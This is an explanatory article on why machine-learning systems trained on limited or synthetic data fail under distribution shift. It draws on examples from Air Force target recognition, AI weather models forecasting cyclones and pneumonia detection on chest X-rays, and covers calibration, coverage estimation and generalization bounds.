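# Brittleness of AI systems trained on limited or synthetic data in complex real-world environments

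## What brittleness, limited data and synthetic data mean

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and many lose accuracy in conditions that the examples did not cover. A system is brittle when a change that a competent person would handle causes a large loss of accuracy. Brittleness matters most where software acts on the physical world, in vehicles, robots, weapons and medical scanners. It is hardest to avoid when developers have few real examples to train the system on, or when some of the examples are artificial.

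A simple example is a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021), a Defense One article, reports remarks about the test by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from nearly overhead. Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time on the new data, but its confidence was 90 percent. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

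This is an official's spoken account, not a published study. Tucker dates the remarks only to a Monday. *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks at DoDIIS21*, an official photograph by Scrinopskie (2021), shows Simpson addressing a defence intelligence conference on Monday, December 6, 2021, which was probably the occasion. The account does not include the number of images, a description of the program or an accuracy figure for the first sensor. Simpson gave 90 percent as the program's confidence while it was failing, but Copp (2021), in *The Air & Space Brief*, presented it as a success rate the program had reported before the change. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from his remarks which of them caused the failure.

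Later figures for a system in service support the same conclusion. Livingstone, writing in Air Force Times in 2026, cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven, a US military targeting platform. Maven identified roughly 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its score fell to under 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The article gives no score for analysts in those conditions, so part of the drop could come from images that nobody could have read.

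The usual definition of brittleness comes from Missy Cummings's *The Surprising Brittleness of AI* (2020), which applies the word to any algorithm that "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her everyday examples are speech software that understands a New Yorker but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia, lane markings half covered by snow, and a traffic sign behind a branch. She attributes the problem to how such systems learn. An algorithm trained on tens of thousands of pictures of stop signs learns mathematical relationships associated with the label "stop sign", and a small change in the scene can break them.

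### Three ways for conditions to change

The training distribution, P(x, y), is the range and frequency of situations that the training examples came from, where x is an input, such as an image, and y is the right answer for it. Q(x, y) is the distribution that the system meets in use. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. The conditions of use are the places, weather, sensors, people and events in which the system has to work, which engineers of automated vehicles call the operational design domain.

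Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the training distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

where P(y | x) is the probability of the answer y given the input x. Two papers on estimating how common each class is in new data, *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) and *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026), define the standard kinds of shift by which piece changes and which stays fixed.

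- Covariate shift changes the inputs: Q(x) differs from P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Two social media platforms may carry very different mixtures of posts, but a given post expresses the same sentiment on either.
- Label shift, also called prior probability shift, changes how often each outcome occurs: Q(y) differs from P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y). Influenza is rarer in July than in January, and the people who have it look just as ill.
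- Concept shift changes the relation between input and outcome: Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x), while Q(x) = P(x). The same newspaper article is local news in one town and world news in another.

Label shift does more harm than it seems to. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, wherever it runs. In a hospital where half the patients are ill, a flagged patient has a 90 percent chance of being ill. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred is ill, that chance is about 8 percent. Someone who knows the new frequencies can correct for this with arithmetic. Concept shift is harder to detect, because the inputs look the same as before and only someone with new labels can tell that the correct answers have changed.

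Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts in which the ratio Q(x, y) / P(x, y) is a function of the input multiplied by a function of the outcome, and shows that any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form. The Air Force test probably combined covariate and label shift, since the new angle changed the images and the new scenes changed the number of missiles to find. A change to the images can also go beyond covariate shift. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues count simulated cloud as covariate shift only while the correct label can still be recovered from the image. Once the cloud hides the field, the relation between image and label has changed too.

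### Lohn's objection

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) pointed out that calling a component "brittle" implies both that it works well within some bounds and that it breaks readily beyond them. He thought neither was certain for deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image and speech recognition.

The best image classifiers of 2020 put the right label first for somewhat under 90 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, even when tested within the bounds, on photographs from the same source as the training ones. Lohn compared this with the failure rates in safety standards. IEC 61508, an industrial standard, grades equipment for occasional use from one failure in ten uses down to one in 10,000, and the classifiers reached only the lowest grade. They fall much further short of the targets for equipment that runs continuously. A system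 that reads ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail no more than once in a thousand hours, the weakest numerical target in aviation.

That sum counts every misread image as a system failure, which is harsh. A vehicle sees the same pedestrian in many frames, and Lohn notes that designers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. But errors on successive frames of one pedestrian are hardly independent, so repetition improves reliability less than it appears to.

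Lohn found that performance mostly declined gradually beyond the bounds. He altered a thousand ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, at ten strengths each, then tested five existing networks on the altered images without retraining. Accuracy usually fell as the alteration grew stronger, though the pattern of decline varied with the alteration and the network. Many small patches did more harm than one large patch covering the same area. Lohn also compared published word error rates for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, and human listeners. On clean recordings of read text, the error rate was 5.15 percent for the machine and 5.83 percent for the humans. On Indian-accented English, the rates were 22.89 and 22.15 percent. Real background noise reduced the machine's accuracy more than the humans', but the machine did not collapse, with error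 rates of 21.59 percent for the machine and 11.84 percent for the humans.

The evidence for gradual decline is weaker than the evidence for failure within bounds. Lohn ran no human comparison on the photographs, and he allows that the recogniser's training set may have contained similar accents and noise. Average accuracy over a thousand images can also fall smoothly even if the system switches abruptly from right to wrong on each image. And he made his alterations in small steps, whereas a new sensor at a new angle changes the input all at once. His work still gives testers a better question to answer, which is how much a given change reduces performance and how often that change will occur.

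### Confidence and calibration

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and its confidence is the highest of these scores. The number is useful only if it matches reality. By the definition that Lehmann and colleagues use, a model is calibrated if

Pr(Y = y | p̂(x) = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1

where p̂(x) is the score that the model gives the answer y. In the plainer version of Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, predictions made with 80 percent confidence should be right about 80 percent of the time.

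The common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. If Simpson's two figures are averages over the same images, the Air Force program had an error of at least 0.65. A low error does not make a model useful, however. If 1 percent of a population is ill, a model that gives every patient a 1 percent chance of illness is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help a doctor distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

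A confident wrong answer is worse than a doubtful one because it is more likely to be accepted without a check. When confidence is low, the system can send the image to a person, take a second look, or rely on radar instead. An operator who accepted every answer above 80 percent confidence would have had little protection against the Air Force program's errors. Some systems have no fallback even when confidence is low. Lohn gives the example of a car without a steering wheel, which cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger.

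Findings on whether confidence falls along with accuracy differ by type of model. Hekler and colleagues compared older and newer image classifiers on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The older models were overconfident and became more so as the images got worse. The newer ones started out underconfident, so the same drift towards overconfidence brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Adjusting the scores after training helped on familiar images. The simplest method, temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's scores by one fitted number, cut the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of one newer model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. Under severe corruption, this kind of adjustment could make calibration worse. It left the error of another newer model, EVA, 0.034 higher than with no adjustment.

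Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, with a small classifier on top. Fifteen were pretrained, and the other was an untrained baseline. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, those pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures had almost the same calibration error in clear conditions as those pretrained on everyday photographs (0.023 and 0.024), but a larger error under the third grade of simulated cloud (0.44 and 0.25). At the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, and a rule that withheld low-confidence answers still let nearly all answers through. One alternative classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

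Good calibration in the laboratory does not guarantee good calibration in use, and a buyer may find no calibration figures for either setting. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers that introduced satellite-image models and found none that reported a calibration measure.

### How data can be limited

The most obvious way data can be limited is in the number of examples. Hekler and colleagues used some medical image datasets with about 800 images, while ImageNet has millions. With so few examples, a model may learn the relation between inputs and answers poorly, even if the training and deployment data come from the same distribution.

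A large dataset can still be limited. A million scans from one hospital cover only one population and one set of practices, so a model can learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer at that hospital but not elsewhere. Data from a single sensor has the same weakness. Cummings told Tucker that models become brittle when too much of their data comes from one vantage point and too little from other angles, distances or conditions. Armed forces are prone to this because they may have a lot of overhead imagery and very little of any other kind. They cannot film more Chinese or Russian missiles the way developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians.

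Most collections miss rare events by chance. If an event appears once in 10,000 images on average, a random set of 5,000 has about a 61 percent chance of containing none. Cummings doubts that it is practical to collect more examples for each newly found gap, because the work is laborious and new gaps keep appearing.

### Synthetic data and its uses

Synthetic data is the usual answer to such shortages. It comes from three places.

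A simulator is a program that computes what a system would sense and what its actions would cause, and it can render scenes that nobody has photographed. Because the simulator places every object, the labels are exact. Lohn mentions video game footage as training material for pedestrian detection, and HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* suggests Nvidia's Omniverse Replicator for building virtual copies of targets. The weakness of simulated data is the reality gap, the difference between the simulated environment and the real one.

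Developers can also alter real examples, as Lohn did with blur and noise. The altered images keep the detail of real photographs but vary only in the ways the developers thought of. The remaining source is a generative model, a network trained on existing examples to produce new ones. Its pictures may look convincing, but it too learned from a limited collection, and a picture it generates for the label "missile" may not show a missile accurately.

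People put all of this to three uses, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

Synthetic data is good enough for training if the finished system does better on real examples from the conditions in which it will be used than it would have without that data. Synthetic images can be crude and still produce this improvement.

When testers use a simulator to search for failures, each failure they find has to recur in reality, or at least be plausible enough to justify a check. A simulator that raises many false alarms can still be useful if it reveals one real fault. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the system is reliable, because the simulator may lack the feature that causes failures in reality.

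Estimating how often a system will fail asks the most of synthetic data. For situations s, the overall failure rate is

failure rate = Σ Q(s) · f(s)

where Q(s) is how often the situation occurs in use and f(s) is how often the system fails in it. Lohn proposed something close to this, with grades running from "in-distribution" to "very far" outside it, an expected frequency for each grade, and a measured performance that artificial samples might help to supply. Suppose 95 percent of situations are familiar and the system fails in 1 percent of them, 4 percent are somewhat unfamiliar with 10 percent failures, and 1 percent are very unfamiliar with 50 percent failures. The total is 1.85 percent, and almost half of it comes from the unfamiliar twentieth of situations. If the very unfamiliar ones are really twice as common, at the expense of the familiar, the total rises to about 2.3 percent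 with no change in the system at all. A good simulator can help with f(s), but the frequencies Q(s) have to come from records of the world in which the system will work.

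## Comparing the training data with the conditions of use

Before testers can estimate how often a system will meet unfamiliar situations, they have to list the situations it could meet. They usually write the list as factors and values. For the Air Force program, the factors would include the sensor, viewing angle, weather and number of missiles, and the viewing angle might be oblique, steep or overhead. Continuous quantities such as distance must be divided into a few bands, and a badly placed boundary can hide a gap in the training data within a band.

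Such lists soon become too long to record in full. Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take a team about two years to record at one a minute, nonstop. Testers therefore count smaller combinations, such as pairs. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each of those has 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 in all. A single recording covers 45 of the 720, so a few dozen well-chosen recordings can cover every pair. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the general measure, t-way coverage, as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset. Counting only valid combinations excludes impossible cases, such as snow at 35°C.

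Tests that cover every pair of values can still miss many triples. The same ten factors have 7,680 triples of values, and 30 recordings can contain at most 3,600 of them. The tests can easily miss a fault that needs a low sun, a wet road and a white lorry together. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) defends the practice of covering pairs with studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations found more than 90 percent of software failures. That figure is a reason to start with pairs, but it concerns software in general and includes combinations of up to four values, so it does not measure the share of a neural network's faults that pairs will catch.

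Checking factors one at a time can miss a gap in the training data, as a storm over Dubai in April 2024 shows. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared the storm with the data used to train several AI weather models. The low-level wind from the south and the humidity were each near the top of the local range, but only their combination was unprecedented. The storm brought nearly twice the region's previous maximum rainfall.

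The same counting can compare two datasets. The tester lists every pair of values in a sample of field data and finds the share that never occurs in the training data, a measure that *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) calls set difference combinatorial coverage. If the field sample contains 600 pairs and the training data lacks 90 of them, the figure is 15 percent, and the developer can collect examples of those 90 pairs next. But a pair counts as covered after one example, which may be far too few for a model to learn from. The measure also misses any factor that the tester did not list.

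### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates how much a record has missed. Testers sort n events into types and count f₁, the number of types that occur exactly once. Then

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

With 300 such types in 10,000 events, the chance is 3 percent.

To see why, suppose the 10,000 events came in random order. Each was equally likely to come last, and the last one was new only if its type occurs nowhere else in the record. That is true of 300 events, so the last event had a 3 percent chance of being new, and the next one has almost the same chance. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of the rule is about 0.61/n. For 10,000 events, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points.

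The 3 percent is the combined probability of all the missing types. There could be a few hundred of them or millions, and many may be harmless. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts events into types. More types will be seen only once if every mixture of rain, speed and time of day is a separate type than if all rain is one type, so the estimate will be higher. In the extreme case, every event is its own type and the estimate is 100 percent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) addresses a related problem, that one example of a situation is seldom enough to prepare a model for it. It sets a minimum number of examples for each situation and estimates how much of the system's use will involve situations with fewer.

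Good's rule assumes that events are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but frames from the same video are not independent. Thirty frames of one overturned lorry count as thirty sightings, even though the fleet encountered the lorry only once. The lorry is then no longer counted in f₁, the number of event types seen exactly once, so the estimate falls. Counting encounters instead of frames mostly solves this.

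A change of site is a worse problem because recounting the existing data cannot fix it. From 10,000 events recorded in Phoenix, a developer can estimate the chance that the fleet's next event there will be of a new kind. That chance may be many times higher in Oslo, with its ice and trams, and the developer needs a record from Oslo to find out. Even 500 events would help, since the typical error of the estimate would then be at most about 3.5 percentage points.

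Frequent checking also causes errors, because a tester who recalculates the estimate every evening and stops at the first low value will tend to stop on one that is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the risk of new types of failure, though not of new situations in general, that remains valid however often the tester looks. The tester places an imaginary bet against the claim that the remaining risk is at least some chosen level, such as 1 percent. The stake grows slightly after each run without a new type of failure and shrinks sharply after a run with one. If the claim is true, the stake will not grow on average, so the tester can reject the claim with 95 percent confidence if the stake reaches 20 times its starting value.

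For a risk of 1 percent, the boldest bet grows by 1 percent per quiet run and needs about 300 quiet runs in a row. Early testing turns up many new failures, which would ruin a bet placed at the outset, so the method spreads the stake over bets of many sizes and starting times. On records of coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than Good-Turing, even when Good-Turing was allowed to assume that the data would be examined only once. Li and colleagues also extend the method to cases where the test tasks come from a different distribution than the tasks in use, but the tester must know how the two differ, which a developer moving from Phoenix to Oslo usually does not.

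### Training a classifier to detect a shift

All this counting requires someone to describe each event. A shift classifier works on the raw inputs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, describe the procedure. The tester labels every training input 0 and every field input 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The better it does, the more the two sets differ. The paper turns its errors into a distance between the sets:

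d = 2(1 − e₀ − e₁)

where e₀ is the share of training inputs that the best available classifier takes for field inputs, and e₁ is the share of field inputs that it takes for training inputs. A classifier that can only guess gets half of each wrong, so d = 0. A perfect one gives d = 2, and one that misjudges 10 percent of each gives 1.6.

A flexible classifier can memorise its examples, so the tester should measure its errors on inputs it did not train on. With 1,000 such inputs from each side, chance typically moves the accuracy about one percentage point away from 50 percent, so an accuracy of 56 percent is strong evidence of a difference. The inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the field also help show what has changed, perhaps a new camera or more night scenes. The tester can do all of this without labelling the field images with correct answers.

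For the same reason, the classifier cannot detect concept shift, such as a hospital's new definition of a disease. One of Ben-David and colleagues' results includes a separate term for such changes, which they expect to be small in practice. Only labelled field data can confirm that the term is small for a particular system.

Rare novelties also barely change the classifier's accuracy. If one field image in a thousand shows something new and the rest match the training data, a classifier that spots every novelty is still only 50.05 percent accurate. The field sample can also miss conditions outside the period it covers, such as snow if the images were taken in June. The classifier can raise a false alarm if it separates the two sets perfectly using a date stamp that has no effect on the system's answers. High accuracy is therefore a reason to inspect the images, while low accuracy is reassuring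 only about common inputs in the period sampled. Recognising a single unfamiliar input during operation requires other methods.

### A limit on the error in use

Ben-David and colleagues also used a divergence of this kind to limit how far a system's error can rise. For a rule that chooses between two answers,

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½d + λ

The d here is a variant of the one above. Two rules that the developer's type of model could learn may disagree at different rates on the training distribution and in the conditions of use, and d is twice the largest difference between those rates over all such pairs. The best joint rule is the single rule whose error on the training distribution and error in use have the lowest sum, and λ is that sum.

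The proof compares the trained rule with the best joint rule. Whenever the trained rule errs in use, either the joint rule errs too or the two disagree, so the trained rule's error in use is at most the joint rule's error in use plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher in use than on the training distribution. On the training distribution, the rules disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors.

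If the error on the training distribution is 3 percent, half the divergence is 40 points and λ is 2 percent, the bound allows an error of 45 percent in use, close to the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. The real error may still be 3 percent, because the divergence reflects the worst pair of rules available, and the trained rule may be unaffected by whatever has changed. A large divergence therefore means that the training-domain score guarantees very little, but it does not show that the system will fail.

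For the bound to reassure anyone, every term would have to be small, and nobody can measure λ without labelled field data. There is also a penalty for estimating the divergence from samples:

4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of inputs from each side, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the type of model is. A linear rule that uses 99 measurements has a V of 100. With 10,000 inputs from each side and δ = 0.05, the penalty alone is about 1.8, or 180 percentage points, so the bound rules out nothing. With a million inputs from each side, the penalty falls to about 22 points. Large neural networks are far more flexible than this linear rule, so they would need much more data to reach the same penalty.

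A few hundred labelled field examples are usually more useful. If the system gets 50 out of 500 wrong, its error in the sampled conditions is about 10 percent, give or take 2.6 points. Developers can also train on such examples. Ben-David and colleagues show that the best weight to give them depends on how far they diverge from the original training data and on how many examples there are of each.

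### Shortcuts and underspecification

How well a system performs depends on the rule it has learned as well as on the divergence between its training data and the conditions of use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, the learning of shortcuts. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes how a network may recognise an object by its background or texture. Collecting more pictures helps little if they all have similar backgrounds.

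In some datasets, the shortcut is the most accurate rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks recorded the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. In other datasets, a sound rule would score just as well as the shortcut, and training may produce either. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently outside that distribution.

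The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, an infected person infects β others a day at the start and stays infectious for D days. Early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, which is all that can be learned about the disease from them. Cases grow at a rate of 0.3 a day both for an illness with β = 0.4 and D = 10 and for one with β = 1.3 and D = 1. But at the peak, about 40 percent of the population has the longer illness, compared with about 3 percent for the shorter one. More early case counts would not distinguish the two, but a small study of how long patients stay infectious would.

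To look for the same thing in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and trained 30 copies of it on ImageNet from different random starts.

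They tested every copy on ordinary held-out photographs, on the same photographs with artificial corruptions at the highest of five strengths, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across copies.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
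| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the ResNet copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If that spread is roughly bell-shaped, the best and worst of the 50 would differ by about 11 points. A developer could not have picked the better copies in advance, because accuracy on ordinary photographs had no clear correlation with accuracy on any of the corruptions. BiT's much larger training set raised its scores on every test, but its copies still varied far more on photographs with altered contrast than on ordinary ones.

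The seed explains only a small part of the failure, though. All the ResNet copies did badly on pixelated images, losing an average of 56 points, which is far more than the spread between copies. On ObjectNet, the spread was small in absolute terms. So training many copies and keeping the best one would not have produced a reliable classifier.

Comparing copies is still useful, because equally accurate copies can err on different images. Pairs of ResNet copies disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary photographs and 51 percent of ObjectNet photographs. A tester can measure disagreement on unlabelled field data and use it to calculate a minimum error rate. When two copies disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. On ObjectNet, that minimum was about 25 percent, but the true error rate was 74 percent because the copies also made many of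 the same mistakes. Low disagreement therefore does not prove that a system is accurate.

In a second test in the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random start for the last stage of training. The versions varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 standard test images, and the smaller sample did not explain the difference. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that has tested one version on its own camera therefore needs to repeat the test after an update, even if the supplier retrained the model in the same way.

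### An experiment with missing cyclones

Few experiments show directly what a gap in the training data does, because real training sets differ in many ways at once. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made the gap themselves. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead and then takes its own forecast as the input for the next six hours. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2015. The researchers measured the strength of a cyclone by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and prepared five training sets:

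- the full record;
- the record without any moment at which pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data;
- a record of that same reduced size that kept the strong cyclones and lost other moments at random;
- the record without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific;
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

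They trained five copies on each set, from different random starts, and tested the 25 models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5 in ERA5. Varying the forecasts' starting conditions as well gave 255 forecasts per storm from each set.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles an hour within 24 hours. The models trained on the full record forecast this intensification about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. The models trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and they kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. For the other storms too, when a forecast began after a cyclone had already passed the 988 hPa limit, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in their training data.

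The models put the cyclones in about the right places and did as well as the other models on weak cyclones and global weather scores, so a forecaster would have had no warning of the error. The models trained on the randomly thinned record did about as well as those trained on the full one, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the error.

Training on strong cyclones in some ocean basins helped the models forecast them in others. Models trained without strong cyclones from one basin still forecast strengthening for every storm tested there, and for many storms they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the models trained on the full record. The Atlantic test was easier because Atlantic storms made up only about 9 percent of the cyclones in the removed data, compared with 51 percent for the Western Pacific.

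The training data contained many strong storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but the models still could not forecast pressures that low in a tropical cyclone. Storms outside the tropics get their energy in a different way, and their winds relate differently to pressure. A coverage list that included only the range of pressures would miss this gap.

Sun and colleagues tested a single model, partly because training it took little compute, and expected newer models to have the same weakness. Their analysis of the Dubai storm, which had inspired the cyclone experiment, covered some newer models, including GraphCast and AIFS. Five days ahead, these two forecast more than 50 mm of rain in 12 hours. The total in ERA5 was 60 mm, and the highest local value in the training data was 33 mm. To find out how GraphCast did this, Sun and colleagues capped the rainfall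 of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm and trained the model further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm, while its wind and pressure patterns stayed accurate and its global scores hardly changed. They concluded that GraphCast had learned to forecast such rain from heavier storms elsewhere, not from lighter rain in Dubai.

This test is harder to interpret than the cyclone experiment because it capped the storms' rainfall instead of removing the storms. The model therefore trained on false values, which could also suppress a real ability to extrapolate. The same study found that GraphCast underestimated heavy rainfall even when its training data included heavy storms. It forecast peaks of 30 to 60 mm for five storms that brought more than 90 mm, although it had trained on storms of up to 126 mm. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to the tendency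 of such networks to smooth out fine detail, which more examples might not fix.

In other respects, recent models forecast cyclones very well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on 178 cyclones. One of them, FGN, forecast the storm's position better than the European weather centre's physics-based system for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But FGN and another of the three, GenCast, still underestimated peak winds. Both had trained on ERA5, which also underestimates peak winds, and the strengths they forecast stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on data with stronger winds. The researchers removed no storms from the training data, so their results don't show whether these models can forecast a cyclone stronger than any in that data.

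Cyclone tracks also include rare cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted tracks better than conventional models overall but worse for the few storms that turned suddenly.

Adding data on the neglected events appears to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a cyclone database as well as general weather data. It forecast intensity better than HAFS, a specialised regional model. However, a database of past storms cannot include one stronger than any on record, and Sun and colleagues suggested using physics-based models to generate such storms. Hakim and Agrawal (2026) took a similar approach in *Gray Swan Factory*, making small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) in a weather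 model. The altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012), but its minimum pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. They propose using such storms as synthetic training data.

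## Testing on data from elsewhere and under controlled changes

Comparing datasets can show that the conditions of use differ from the training data, but only a test can measure how the difference affects a particular system. Testers can run the system on data from a new place, where all the differences from the original place affect it at once, including those nobody thought to list. The score is therefore realistic, but the cause of any drop is hard to identify. Testers can also stay in a familiar setting and change one thing at a time, such as the camera's position. If the score falls, they know which change caused it, but they learn nothing about changes they did not think to test.

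Many tests on data from elsewhere come from medicine, because a model built in one hospital is often later used in others. Robotics has many tests under controlled changes, since a simulator can repeat the same task exactly with one thing altered.

### Chest X-rays from another hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test of this kind, which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The researchers trained one neural network on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), one on those from Mount Sinai Hospital, and one on both. They kept all the X-rays from the third system, a network of hospitals in Indiana, for testing.

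Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The table shows the AUC on X-rays that the networks had not trained on.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
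| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on a mixture of new X-rays from the two, far higher than its score on either hospital alone. The mixture was easier because 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH's, so a network could raise its score a lot by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

Mount Sinai supplied about 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20 percent of those without. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore have an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86, the average of the share of pneumonia images in the upper group and the share of other images in the lower group. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images. The hospital was also easy to recognise, since a network they trained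 to do so was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from each hospital.

To test whether differences in disease rates could cause the problem, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5 percent had pneumonia overall. They varied only how those cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on Indiana's images as on the training hospitals' images. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on the training hospitals' images but not on Indiana's. Varying the rates identified a cause that the test at a new site could only suggest.

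The Indiana scores are uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95 percent confidence interval for the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The two networks trained on single hospitals had no statistically significant drop in score in Indiana, but with so few cases the test could have missed a substantial one. Some of the differences in score may also come from the labels rather than the images, because people labelled the Indiana images after reading the radiologists' reports, while software labelled those from the other two hospitals.

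DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same weakness in recent systems for detecting COVID-19, which looked accurate but failed in new hospitals because they relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The researchers attributed this to the way developers had gathered the training images, which they considered almost ideal for teaching shortcuts. They also warned that good results on outside data do not prove that a system has learned to recognise the disease. If the images of ill and healthy patients also come from different kinds of scanner at the new site, a system that recognises the scanner will still pass the test.

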